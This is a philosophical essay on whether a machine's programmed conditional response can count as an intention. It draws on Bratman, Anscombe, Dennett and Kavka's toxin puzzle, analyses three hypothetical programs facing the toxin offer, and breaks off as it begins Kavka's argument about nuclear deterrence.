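# Human and machine intention: whether a programmed conditional response can be an intention

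## What an intention is, and the argument that a programmed response is not one

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. People form intentions about the next few seconds and the next ten years, and much of what they do comes from intentions they formed earlier. Philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of state an intention is. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used some of the philosophers' answers to design programs that plan. Both groups have also argued over whether a machine can have an intention of its own, or whether the word only describes what its designers and users wanted from it.

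Suppose Paul is at a party and intends to leave if a rival arrives. An engineer has programmed the electronic lock on the building's back door to close if a sensor trips. Paul has a *conditional intention*, an intention to do something if a stated condition is met. The lock has a *programmed conditional response*, a preset rule that makes a system give a certain output when it receives a certain input. Both fit the form "if this happens, do that". What does Paul have that the lock may lack?

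Most human intentions carry conditions, so the "if" in a programmed response does not distinguish it from an intention. Ferrero (2009) points out in *Conditional Intentions* that people who say "I will do it" rarely mean that they will do it no matter what. The legal scholar Gregory Klass gives the example of someone who intends, without any stated condition, to go to a meeting, but does not intend to go if the organisers cancel it and may stay away if something more important comes up. Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, distinguishes more sharply between plain and conditional intentions. He describes a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan, where the condition bears on the person's interests, is still unsettled for him, and is something he can find out about without undue burden. Paul's case fits this well because he does not know whether the rival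 will come, he cares, and he can find out just by watching the entrance.

In 2012 a member of the public asked a panel of philosophers whether a computer that is waiting for a signal before it runs some code intends to run it. Louise Antony (2012) replied that the delay is irrelevant. Someone who intends to type the letter "x" does so almost at once, and someone who intends to write a philosophy paper may take months to start, but both have intentions. For Antony, the issue is what it takes to have an intention at all.

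### Desire, prediction and intentionality

A person can want to do something without intending to do it. She may long to scream at her boss, for example, but have firmly decided to keep quiet. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how ordinary people distinguish the two. They looked for the cues that lead people to speak of a desire or an intention, and set aside the question of what intentions really are.

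One cue that distinguishes an intention from a desire is its content. A person can want an athlete to win, but she can intend only her own actions. In press text from the NEXIS database, the content of intention verbs (intend, plan, decide) referred to the agent in 98 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for desire verbs (want, wish, hope).

Another cue is the state's place in reasoning, since people tend to treat desires as inputs to deliberation and intentions as its results. Malle and Knobe gave students short passages with the verb missing. In one, Carl would like his relatives to think him generous, "so he _____ to make a large charity donation", and 97 percent chose a verb of intention. When the same clause described Carl before he had looked into any charities, 43 percent did.

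The remaining cue is commitment, which for Malle and Knobe means that the person has decided and regards the question as closed. Students read about a woman who might move to Europe. When she had already given notice, 84 percent chose a verb of intention. The figure fell to 41 percent when the passage mentioned only that the move was for next year, and to 15 percent when the move was a childhood dream for "some day".

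These were students filling in blanks on mass questionnaires, in samples of 109 and 206, so the figures are evidence about a concept that English speakers share, not about the state itself. They are still useful because the argument against the machine relies on that ordinary concept.

Doing something *intentionally* is a related notion with its own literature. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, recount that when Malle and Knobe asked students in 1997 to define it, their answers had five components: a desire, a belief, an intention, skill, and awareness of what one is doing. Quillien and German's simpler proposal is that people judge that an agent did X intentionally to the extent that X depended causally, in the normal way, on how much the agent wanted it. They imagine a king whose advisers read his wishes off a brain sensor and build a bridge without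 asking him. His wish caused the bridge to be built, but he did not build it intentionally, because the wish had its effect without any decision on his part. Both definitions require someone who wanted the result, and with the lock the obvious candidate is the engineer.

An intention also differs from a prediction, even though "I am going to leave" can express both. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) summarises an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Paul's friends may predict that he will be gone a minute after the rival walks in. If he stays, they were wrong and should revise their opinion of him, whereas Paul,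 if he still means to go, has to leave.

Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), cites Paul Grice's observation that it is peculiar to assert "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". Some philosophers conclude that an intention includes a belief that one will act, but others think the oddity has another explanation.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. Beliefs and desires have it as well as intentions, so despite the name it is not the same thing as intention. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes an intrinsic form, in which a state has meaning for the one who is in it, from a derived form, in which outsiders supply the meaning. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way. Keshet remarks that a thermometer showing the wrong figure is malfunctioning,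 not mistaken.

A state or a sentence can be about something without being an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. On Ruth Millikan's theory, words are about things when they do their job by mapping onto the world, and Grindrod has argued that a language model's words meet this condition. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the model produces them intentionally.

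The distinction between intrinsic and derived also applies to intention. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines the sceptical view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. A *derived intention* is one that people credit to a machine only because its designer or user had it. Nobody disputes that the lock has an intention in this sense, but there is disagreement over whether a machine can have any other kind.

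### Four accounts, and what each would require of a machine

According to Setiya, Anscombe began from action and held that an action is intentional when a certain question "Why?" applies to it. The question asks for the agent's reason, and the agent can answer it because she knows what she is doing. If someone asks Paul at the coat rack why he is putting on his coat, he can reply that he is leaving. Anscombe saw no sharp division between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to this question, and she did not think that intending to do something in the future required a separate mental state. Some philosophers who follow her hold that intending to do something is already being under way towards doing it.

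Conditional intentions are hard to fit with that last idea. Setiya mentions someone who intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and it is hard to say what action this person has embarked on. The same is true of Paul while he is still dancing. Anscombe's account sets a demanding test for a machine. An engineer can explain why the lock closed by pointing to the sensor, but the sensor is only a cause. The machine itself would have to know what it was doing and answer "Why?" with the reason on which it acted.

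Donald Davidson at first thought that talk of the intention with which someone acts does not name a distinct state. On this view, a person acts with an intention when she favours some kind of action and believes she is doing an action of that kind, and this attitude and belief together cause what she does and make sense of it. They have to cause it "in the right way". Setiya describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

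Davidson later saw that this left out "pure intending", as when someone intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. He then proposed that an intention is an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, which a person can hold only if her beliefs allow that she will perform it. Critics replied that a smoker may judge unconditionally that she ought to quit and still decide to go on smoking. To meet Davidson's conditions, a machine would need attitudes in favour of some outcome, beliefs about how to bring it about, and a suitable causal path from these to its output. Berkich argues that it would not need self-consciousness, because it would be enough for the machine to represent, of itself, that doing one thing will achieve another.

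Michael Bratman's account gives most weight to time. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" that people are disposed to retain without reconsideration and to use in further reasoning about means. *Reconsideration* here means reopening a settled question about what to do. If Paul intends to leave when the rival comes, he does not promise anyone a lift at midnight, he keeps his coat within reach, and he does not debate whether to leave each time the doorbell rings. His plan is partial, and he fills in the details as the evening goes on.

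Bratman adds the norms that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and coherent as to means and ends. In a version of the means-end norm that he later adopted, it is irrational to combine intending an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending the means. A person can resolve this by taking up the means or giving up the end, so the norm does not require anyone to keep a bad plan. It is harder to explain why a person should stick to an intention when doing so serves her badly, and Setiya reports that this remains in dispute. To have an intention on Bratman's account, a machine would need a state that persists, rules out conflicting plans, sets off a search for means, and comes up for revision when there is cause. Programmers took up this account more directly than any other. Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously,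 or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, cautions that "belief", "desire" and "intention" have a thinner sense in the resulting programs than in ordinary use.

Daniel Dennett denies that having an intention depends on any special inner organisation. People predict what a toaster will do from what it is designed to do, which Dennett calls the design stance. A chess program is too complicated to predict this way, so an opponent asks what a rational player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. If it keeps predicting the program's moves, then on Dennett's view the program really does have beliefs, desires and intentions. So to have intentions, a machine would need behaviour with a rational pattern, rich enough that describing it in these terms helps to predict it. Antony thinks Dennett might well grant an intention to the computer waiting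 for its signal, though he would want to see more of its behaviour first.

Keshet objects that attributing intentions to a system can help predict its behaviour without showing that it has any. People can treat a system as if it had beliefs even if those beliefs mean nothing to the system. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends a cautious use of Dennett, in which researchers adopt the intentional stance to describe a system's behaviour precisely but leave open whether it has a mind.

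### The argument in steps

No single writer appears to have made the whole argument against the lock, but its parts are familiar and fit together as follows.

1. An intention binds a person over time. He keeps it, plans around it and does not reopen the question without cause, yet he can drop it for a reason.
2. An intention engages the person emotionally. The intended act, or its failure, matters to him.
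3. An intention can put the person in contradiction with himself.
4. A programmed conditional response does none of this for the system that has it.
5. A state that does none of this is not an intention.
6. Therefore a programmed conditional response is not an intention.

Premise 1 combines two requirements that are in tension. The first is *commitment over time*, which comes almost directly from Bratman. The second is *responsiveness to reasons*, the capacity to form, keep or drop an intention because of what counts for or against the act. Paul may decide to stay if he learns that the rival has come to apologise, whereas the lock closes on burglars and firefighters alike until somebody rewrites the rule.

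The emotional premise (premise 2) has less support in the literature. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, lists the claim that computers have no natural interests among objections that people had already "mounted and rebutted", and Ludwig's definition ties conditional intentions to the person's interests. But none of the four accounts requires feeling as such. Setiya reports a consensus that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, but explains that this wanting is thin. Its basic sign is that one tries to get the thing, so even a person who acts reluctantly, out of duty, wants in this sense. Premise 2 could therefore mean that every intention comes with a felt emotion, or only that the person has something at stake. The second reading is easier to defend for people, and a machine might meet it more easily.

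Self-contradiction takes two easily confused forms. In the first, a person intends to do what he believes he will not do. Malle and Knobe's example is "I intend to go to the party tonight but I'm sure that I won't", which they expect listeners to find perplexing, though they had no data on this. They report that Anscombe thought such a state possible, that others rule it out, and that Alfred Mele holds that a person can intend an act while doubting that he will do it but not while believing that he won't. In the second form, a person acts against an intention he still holds, as when Paul sees the rival come in, still means to go, and accepts another drink. In both forms the person falls short of his own standard, whereas a lock whose bolt jams falls short only of the engineer's, much as Keshet's thermometer does.

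The argument needs premise 5 because premises 1 to 3 describe what intentions do in people, which does not settle what a state must do to count as an intention. As premise 5 is worded, the argument does not rule out a machine state with just one of the three features. A stricter premise could require all three, but a single human intention that lacked one would refute it, and Antony's intention to type the letter "x" involves hardly any emotion.

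Keshet's own argument is the most similar recent one. It holds that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the ability to take on an action as one's own and answer for it. That ability requires intrinsic intentionality, and Keshet says language models lack both this and any capacity to own what they produce. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that anything has meaning for the system. This argument covers premise 1 and part of premise 3. It contains no premise about emotion, and its conclusion concerns responsibility, so someone could accept either it or the argument about intentions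 and reject the other.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Premise 4 can be read as the strong claim that no program could ever do what premises 1 to 3 describe, or as the weak claim that simple programs such as the lock's do not, though more elaborate ones might. Berkich likewise distinguishes "machines are not agents" from the much bolder "machines cannot be agents". Baker defends the bolder claim, arguing that forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, which no program can supply. Berkich observes that an argument of this kind needs a property that agents must have and machines cannot have, and that its force depends on how clearly the property meets both conditions.

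Antony holds something close to the weak claim. She thinks of beliefs and desires as functional states involving representations, and sees no reason in principle why a computer could not have them. She thought the computers of 2012 lacked them because their symbols meant only what people took them to mean. Keshet's claim falls in between. It covers every system that learns by predicting the next piece of text and produces its output by sampling, including models that write out intermediate reasoning, but not every conceivable machine.

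Others doubt that argument alone can settle the matter. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats it as largely an empirical question whether AI systems have beliefs and other stable states of that sort. That position is incompatible with the strong claim but leaves the weak one open. In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) argues that a robot raising its arm differs from somebody lifting the arm for it, just as a person raising her arm differs from the arm merely going up. He concludes that either robots have intentions or intention is not what separates an action from a movement.

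A single program with the right features would refute the strong claim but not the weak one, while no number of locks and thermostats can establish the strong claim. The cases therefore range from fixed rules to systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance. Several concern people, because premises 1 to 3 and premise 5 could be wrong about them.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, about a reward for merely forming an intention | Premises 1 and 3: whether people can form an intention without a reason to act on it, and while believing they will not act on it |
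| A threat handed over to a machine | Premises 1 and 2: whether a response that nobody can drop, and that matters nothing to the machine, is still an intention |
| People's if-then plans, including what Bratman calls personal policies, beside a wasp's fixed routine | Premise 5: whether a nearly automatic response can be an intention when a person has it |
| Planning programs that keep or drop goals | Premise 4, on commitment over time and reconsideration |
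| A language model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line | Premise 4, on whether a state formed in advance guides what comes later |
| A language model that says what it will do | Premises 3 and 4: whether a mismatch between statement and conduct amounts to self-contradiction |
| A trading program in court | Premise 4, on whether the program has any intention beyond a derived one |

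## The toxin puzzle, an intention people cannot form at will

*The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), describes a case which suggests that people cannot always intend what it would benefit them to intend. In this respect, forming an intention seems unlike programming a lock, since an engineer can give a lock any rule she likes, however pointless.

### The offer

An eccentric billionaire shows a person a vial of toxin that would make anyone who drank it painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. The billionaire will pay a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the person is certain that it works. If it detects the intention, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. He is then free to change his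 mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

Suppose the billionaire approaches Paul, the party guest. If Paul plans at midnight to collect the money and leave the vial alone, he does not intend to drink. So he considers actually drinking, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Then he notices that drinking cannot earn him the money, because the payment will either have gone through or not by the time he picks up the vial in the afternoon. Planning to intend tonight and change his mind tomorrow would not work either, because nobody can intend to do something while planning to change his mind about it, and Kavka remarks that such a person at most intends to intend.

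The contract bars Paul from getting round this by giving himself a separate reason to drink. He cannot promise a friend who would never release him, sign away all his assets to the political party he likes least if he fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill him if he fails. He also cannot hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the relevant facts. Someone who took pride in never breaking a promise to himself might manage to form the intention, but Kavka stipulates that the recipient of the offer is not such a person. As midnight approaches, all Paul can do is grit his teeth and mutter that he will drink the toxin.

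### Why the intention is hard to form

Kavka proposes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons to act. These reasons are features of the act or its possible consequences that the person values. Paul has no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so he cannot intend to drink. He would gladly put up with the illness to earn the million, so fear is not the obstacle. If intentions were inner performances, or commands that people give themselves, he would only need to watch the clock and give the command at midnight.

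He does have an excellent reason to intend to drink. The million is what Kavka elsewhere calls an *autonomous effect*, one that comes from having an intention, whether or not the person carries it out. The reasons for intending to do something are usually just the reasons for doing it, but here they differ, as they do for the conditional intentions in Kavka's 1978 paper on deterrence. People then judge the intention partly by its effects and partly by whether the act would be rational, and the two standards conflict. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. Reasons for action constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe.

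Autonomous effects can still move people to form intentions in ordinary life. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, mentions someone who decides now between two future options so that he can stop thinking about them and get on with an important task. He benefits from deciding, but he also has some reason to choose the option he picks, whereas Paul has no reason to drink the toxin. Harman (1998), in a chapter also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, observes that the million would be easier to get if the billionaire paid for drinking the toxin and not just for intending to.

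How sure can anyone be that Paul would fail? Rudy-Hiller reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention simply by deciding to. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, thinks that real experiments are possible even with today's imperfect lie detectors, but knows of none. The claim therefore depends on argument. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the steps:

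1. Whether Paul has the money does not depend on what he does in the afternoon.
2. So he will have no good reason to drink, and the pain is a substantial reason not to.
3. He knows this at midnight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what he believes to be fundamentally irrational.
5. Therefore Paul cannot form the intention.

### Whether a good plan makes the drinking rational

Some philosophers deny step 2. They think that Paul can win the million by sincerely meaning to drink the toxin and then drinking it, and that this would be rational. David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, addresses the question with a story adapted from Hume. Two neighbouring farmers would each do better by helping each other harvest than by working alone. The first farmer's crops ripen a week earlier. Once they are in, helping his neighbour will take effort and bring him no benefit, because he is selling up and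 retiring to Florida. He knows he will then have sufficient reason not to help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will. He is also a poor liar, so his neighbour realises that he won't help, and each harvests alone.

Gauthier thinks that this farmer is mistaken about his reasons and should compare whole courses of action instead of single acts. Of the courses he can choose, the best is to give a sincere assurance and honour it. Giving a sincere assurance and later breaking it would leave him better off still, and people do this, but nobody can choose it as a course of action, because anyone who chooses to give a sincere assurance already intends to honour it.

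Levy applies this to the toxin. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of pain, while never intending to drink brings neither. The first course is better, so on Gauthier's view drinking is rational as part of it. Intending to drink and then changing one's mind would be better still, but a person cannot plan to do this. Once the money has arrived, Paul should reconsider only if carrying out his plan would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. He would still be better off, so he should drink.

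Levy agrees that the intention is rational, because it pays, but denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier ranks courses of action by comparing their outcomes. By the same method, drinking is worse than leaving the vial alone, because it causes a day of pain and gains nothing. Gauthier argues that people who stick to their best plans do better in the long run than people who choose act by act. Levy replies that this could be true even if some of the acts in those plans were irrational.

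Gauthier could object that the comparison begs the question, since he proposes that people should not judge the acts in a plan one at a time. But that proposal needs independent support, and Levy finds none. Levy also points out that Gauthier accepts elsewhere that a rational course can have irrational parts. Treating the intention as a promise to oneself does not help either. Levy thinks such a promise would create at most a practical obligation to serve one's own interests, and by the afternoon Paul's interests favour not drinking the toxin. This seems right to me, though it shows only that Gauthier has not made his case.

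Michael Bratman values the stability of plans, but he does not think it makes drinking the toxin rational. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he defends habits of leaving settled questions closed, while trying to avoid "rule-worship", following a rule even where it plainly does no good. He discusses the puzzle in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998). As Rudy-Hiller summarises his "linking principle", a person may count the autonomous benefits of an intention when deciding whether to form it, so long as he expects that carrying it out will be rational. Paul expects that drinking the toxin will not be rational, so this condition is not met.

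That leaves the question of when to stick to a plan that has become unattractive. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two answers that Bratman rejects. Under "sophistication", a person follows his ranking of the options at the time of action, and so gives in to temptation. Under "strong resolution", he follows the ranking he had when he made the plan, which the notes compare to "a machine that is locked into the plan". According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objects that resolution stops people from changing course when they have come to rank their options differently.

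Bratman's own solution adds a no-regret condition. The person must expect that at the end he would be glad to have stuck to the plan and would regret it if he had not. Suppose Paul resolves before a party to stop after two drinks. When someone offers him a third, he would like to accept, but he should refuse because the next morning he will be glad if he refused and sorry if he did not. In the toxin puzzle, sticking to the plan would make the person ill for nothing, and he would not regret leaving the toxin alone.

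Paul might avoid the problem if he never reopened the question. Hinchman (2017) holds that an intention can make it rational to follow through even if the person would abandon it after deliberating again. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two versions of the linking principle. On the weak version, people should not form an intention that they believe they should later reconsider and revise. On the strong version, they should not form one that they believe they should revise if they reconsidered it. Paul's intention would violate the strong version. It would satisfy the weak version only if he could reasonably go all the next day without reconsidering, which is hard to accept when he has hours to think and a day's illness to avoid.

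### Ted, who will drink the toxin anyway

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tries to construct a person who could win the prize. An evil genius is determined to make Ted drink every non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him. Ted has mistaken toxins for iced tea, and when he grew more careful, he began drinking them in his sleep. The genius does not care whether Ted drinks them intentionally. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and get a million dollars for it.

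Ted knows he has no reason to drink the toxin. But he has no reason to drop his intention to drink it, because dropping it would not save him from being ill. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. So at midnight he decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake the next day and drink it, and Mele concludes that he wins the prize.

Mele argues that Ted can intend to drink even though he regards drinking as inevitable, because he still has to settle whether he drinks intentionally or unintentionally. He has no preference between the two, and people who face equally good options can pick one for an outside reason, such as the toss of a coin. Ted picks drinking intentionally because of the million. In a more realistic case from Rudy-Hiller, Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, can tell during a dull talk that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse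 at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control, and so she curses intentionally, although she would have cursed in any case.

If Ted succeeds, step 4 is false as it stands, and so is the claim that every intention is based on a reason for the act. Mele thinks ordinary people fail because they see no reason to drink and so are convinced they will not even try, and nobody can intend to do what he is convinced he will not even try to do. Ted has no such conviction. At midnight his intention is rational because having it earns him money. By the afternoon he has no reason to keep it or to drop it, so he is stuck with it. The commitment described in premise 1 can therefore continue without a reason to support it, as long as there is no reason against it.

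Rudy-Hiller thinks that reasons are fundamental after all, but he means motivating reasons rather than normative ones. A normative reason justifies an act, while a motivating reason is the motive that explains it, good or bad. People who give in to temptation, or who do what they think is wrong, may lack a justification, but they have motives. His principle is that a person cannot intend to do something if he believes he will have no motivating reason that could explain his doing it intentionally. Ted can explain his drinking by saying that he formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it, but Paul cannot expect to have such an explanation.

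Rudy-Hiller admits that this is hard to accept, since Ted's intention must itself be his motive for carrying it out. Another difficulty is that Paul differs from Ted in that he would have a normative reason to revoke the intention. Justification therefore still seems to be a condition on keeping the intention, if not on forming it. This fits Rudy-Hiller's remark that he and Bratman are not rivals, since he asks whether Paul can form the intention at midnight, while Bratman asks whether it could rationally survive until the afternoon.

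The case also bears on one form of self-contradiction, intending what one believes one will not do. A weightlifter may intend to lift a bar while believing that he will fail, but he will at least try. Paul would have to intend to drink while convinced that he will not even lift the vial to his lips. Even if Anscombe was right that people can intend what they believe they will not do, Rudy-Hiller leaves open whether they can intend what they believe they will not even try to do. If Mele is right, nobody can, at least not consciously, and Premise 3 has to depend on milder contradictions than Paul's, or on people who act against an intention they still hold.

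### Three programs before the billionaire

None of these philosophers puts a program in Paul's place. In the following example, which is original analysis, each program controls a robot that can drink the toxin. Drinking it causes damage that costs 10,000 dollars to repair.

The first program contains a fixed instruction to drink the toxin at three in the afternoon, and nothing it computes can remove that instruction. The second recalculates the best act at every moment and stores no plans. The third compares whole policies in advance, adopts the best one and keeps to it.

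The first program drinks whatever happens. It ends with 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 dollars if its instruction counts as an intention, and loses 10,000 if it does not. When the time comes to drink, the second program compares 0 for not drinking with −10,000 for drinking, because the million has already been either paid or withheld. It will not drink, and the scanner finds nothing at midnight that would lead it to drink, so it ends with 0.

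The third program compares policies before midnight. A policy of drinking is worth 990,000 if the scanner counts it as an intention, and a policy of not drinking is worth 0. The program cannot choose a policy of intending to drink and then leaving the vial, because any policy on which the robot leaves the vial is a policy of not drinking. So it adopts the policy of drinking and carries it out. If it had information that policies do not count as intentions, it would adopt the policy of not drinking and end with 0.

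| Program | Payoff if its midnight state counts as an intention to drink | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Works out the best act afresh | No such state to count | $0 |
| Chooses a policy and keeps to it | $990,000 | $0 |

The third program does not need a perfect scanner to do better than the second. In Wapner's model, someone who intends to drink and truthfully says so can expect pM − T, where M is the prize, T is the cost of the illness and p is the chance that the scanner is right. Someone who truthfully denies having the intention can expect (1 − p)M. With the figures used here, and with policies counting as intentions, the two amounts are equal when p is 0.505. If the scanner is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is 890,000 dollars for the third program and 100,000 dollars for the second. Wapner concludes that the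 model recommends something a rational person cannot do.

By Rudy-Hiller's standard, the scanner should report no intention in the first program. He says that forming an intention does not put a person into "autopilot mode", because the person can still check whether the act makes sense to them. If the only explanation of what someone will do is a mechanism that bypasses their agency, they can predict the act but cannot intend it. The program is disposed to drink, but not for any reason of its own. Its engineer may have written the instruction in order to win the million, but in that case the intention is derived from the engineer's. The robot would drink even if its sensors showed at noon that the vial contained an acid that would destroy it.

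Though somebody else installed the instruction, that does not by itself show that it isn't an intention. Kavka's contract forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, which would be pointless if an implanted state could not be an intention. The important difference is that a hypnotised person who learned that the vial contained acid could presumably drop the intention, while the first program cannot drop its instruction.

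The second program fails for a different reason from Paul, as a change of drink shows. If the billionaire paid for an intention to drink lemonade, Paul could form it and collect the money at once. The equivalent for the robot is a harmless oil that it needs. The second program will predictably drink the oil, but it stores no plans, so it has not settled on anything at midnight. Dennett might credit it with an intention based on its behaviour. On an account like Bratman's, it fails the scan for an intention to drink the toxin because it would fail a scan for any intention.

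The third program is harder to judge. Like Ted, it adopts its policy for the policy's benefits, and the policy then controls what it does. But Ted could abandon his intention if he had a reason to, whereas the third program is the machine from the lecture notes that is locked into its plan. A lock does not always undermine an intention. In Rudy-Hiller's example, an academic named Myrna still has intentions when she installs an application that blocks her email so that she can keep to her deadlines. Elsewhere he sets aside cases in which people give up control over what they will do later, such as Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast and, once tied, does not intentionally refrain from jumping. If the program's lock would make it drink acid, the program is closer to Ulysses than to Myrna. Premise 1 requires both commitment over time and responsiveness to reasons, and the program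 has only the first, so the scanner should not report an intention here either.

### Whether a program that responds to reasons meets the same difficulty

These results suggest that the first program escapes the paradox only because it has no reasons for or against drinking, and that a program that did respond to reasons would be in Paul's position. Van Hees and Roy (2007) give some formal support to this in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*. They represent the puzzle as a decision tree in which forming the intention is a move. An ideal agent must choose the plan with the highest payoff, and any plan that includes forming an intention to do something must also include doing it. Intending to drink and then not drinking has the highest payoff but violates the second requirement, and intending to drink and then drinking violates the first because its payoff is lower.

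They also prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention, and that intention can have autonomous effects, some set of payoffs will produce the same clash. The proof does not depend on assumptions about bodies or feelings. Together with Kavka's point that fear is not the obstacle, this suggests that the difficulty does not involve emotional engagement.

Even so, the inference goes too far. If the third program can reconsider its policy when there is cause, it can store a plan to drink oil, keep it overnight and drop it if the oil turns out to be acid. It then passes the test that the second program failed. Computer scientists have run experiments on how readily programs should reconsider, but the relevant issue here is the rule a program uses when it does.

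Under Gauthier's rule, the program drops a plan only if carrying it out would leave it worse off than never having made it. It compares 990,000 with 0 and drinks the toxin. If it detects at noon that the vial would do two million dollars' worth of damage, it compares −1,000,000 with 0 and doesn't drink. Under Bratman's no-regret condition, it compares ending up with 990,000 if it keeps the plan with ending up with 1,000,000 if it drops it, so it would drop the plan. It can work this out before midnight, so it never forms the intention and ends with 0.

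A program can therefore respond to some reasons and still win the million, though it may not respond to all the reasons it should. Levy would presumably say that the program with Gauthier's rule acts irrationally at three o'clock, but he would say the same about a person who followed that rule. The dispute about the program is the same as the dispute about Paul, and the puzzle gives no reason to settle them differently.

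### Broken or irrational

Someone who thinks human intentions differ from programmed responses can accept these payoffs and still object to the comparison. If the robot's arm jams and the vial stays full, the program or its machinery is broken. This is a *malfunction*, a failure to do what a designer or user meant the system to do. If Paul still intends to leave the party but sees the rival arrive and accepts another drink, he is irrational, though nothing in him need be broken. *Irrationality* is a conflict among a person's own attitudes, or between his attitudes and his conduct. Somebody has to repair the robot, but Paul can resolve the conflict himself by leaving or by giving up the intention.

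The contrast applies to those who form an intention and then fail to act on it, or who hold it alongside a conflicting belief. It does not apply to Paul, who misses the million because he is rational, or to the second program, which misses it while working perfectly. Wapner notes that someone who irrationally believed an afternoon act could affect an earlier payment would have a better chance of winning.

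The distinction between malfunction and irrationality does not divide people neatly from programs. When Ted drinks a toxin in his sleep, something has gone wrong, but he is not being irrational. Suppose the revised third program stores a plan to drink at three but forecasts that it will not drink, and so books the robot for other work. Its engineer will call this a bug. It is also an inconsistency between a plan and a forecast, which a program that checks its plans could find and remove without outside help. Similarly, a neuroscientist might trace Paul's acceptance of an extra drink to a fault in his brain, but it would still be irrational of him to accept the drink.

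The defender can reply that the standard is not the program's own. The program checks its plans only because an engineer wrote the check, and it has nothing at stake in passing. This reply is convincing for the fixed instruction, as it was for the lock, but less so for a program that revises its own plans, because people also get standards from outside. Rudy-Hiller imagines a strong-willed woman who keeps to her intentions because her parents shamed her as a child whenever she broke a commitment. He counts her intentions as rational so long as she forms and keeps them for good reasons.

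So the defender needs some other account of what makes a standard one's own. It could be Keshet's claim that nothing has meaning for a language model, or the idea that a person has something at stake. The toxin puzzle supports neither, because it arises for any agent that acts for reasons and can foresee what it will do.

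## Threats carried out by a machine

Kavka wrote about nuclear deterrence five years before he wrote about the toxin. In both cases a person would benefit from having an intention that she would have no good reason to carry out. Unlike Paul, a country whose leaders cannot bring themselves to intend nuclear retaliation has an alternative. Its engineers can build a machine that will retaliate whatever the leaders intend. If the machine deters an enemy as well as a human intention would, does it have an intention too?

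### The special deterrent situation

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation facing a hostile nuclear power. Its leaders believe that only the threat of retaliation will prevent an attack, and they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. They also know that once a surprise attack had destroyed their country, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to wipe out the human race. Kavka calls this a *special deterrent situation*. A defender is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

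1. She probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people if she is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. This intention would very probably deter the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence took place, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

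Kavka expects few real situations to meet the first condition, because a defender can usually bluff. He later reworded the third condition, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, to cover probabilities as well as amounts of harm. For example, suppose that an attack and the retaliation would each do 100 units of harm, and that the chance of an attack without a threat is 10 percent. The expected harm without a threat is then 10 units. If retaliation is certain to follow an attack, an attack leads to 200 units of harm, so the threat is worth making only if it cuts the chance of an attack to below 5 percent.

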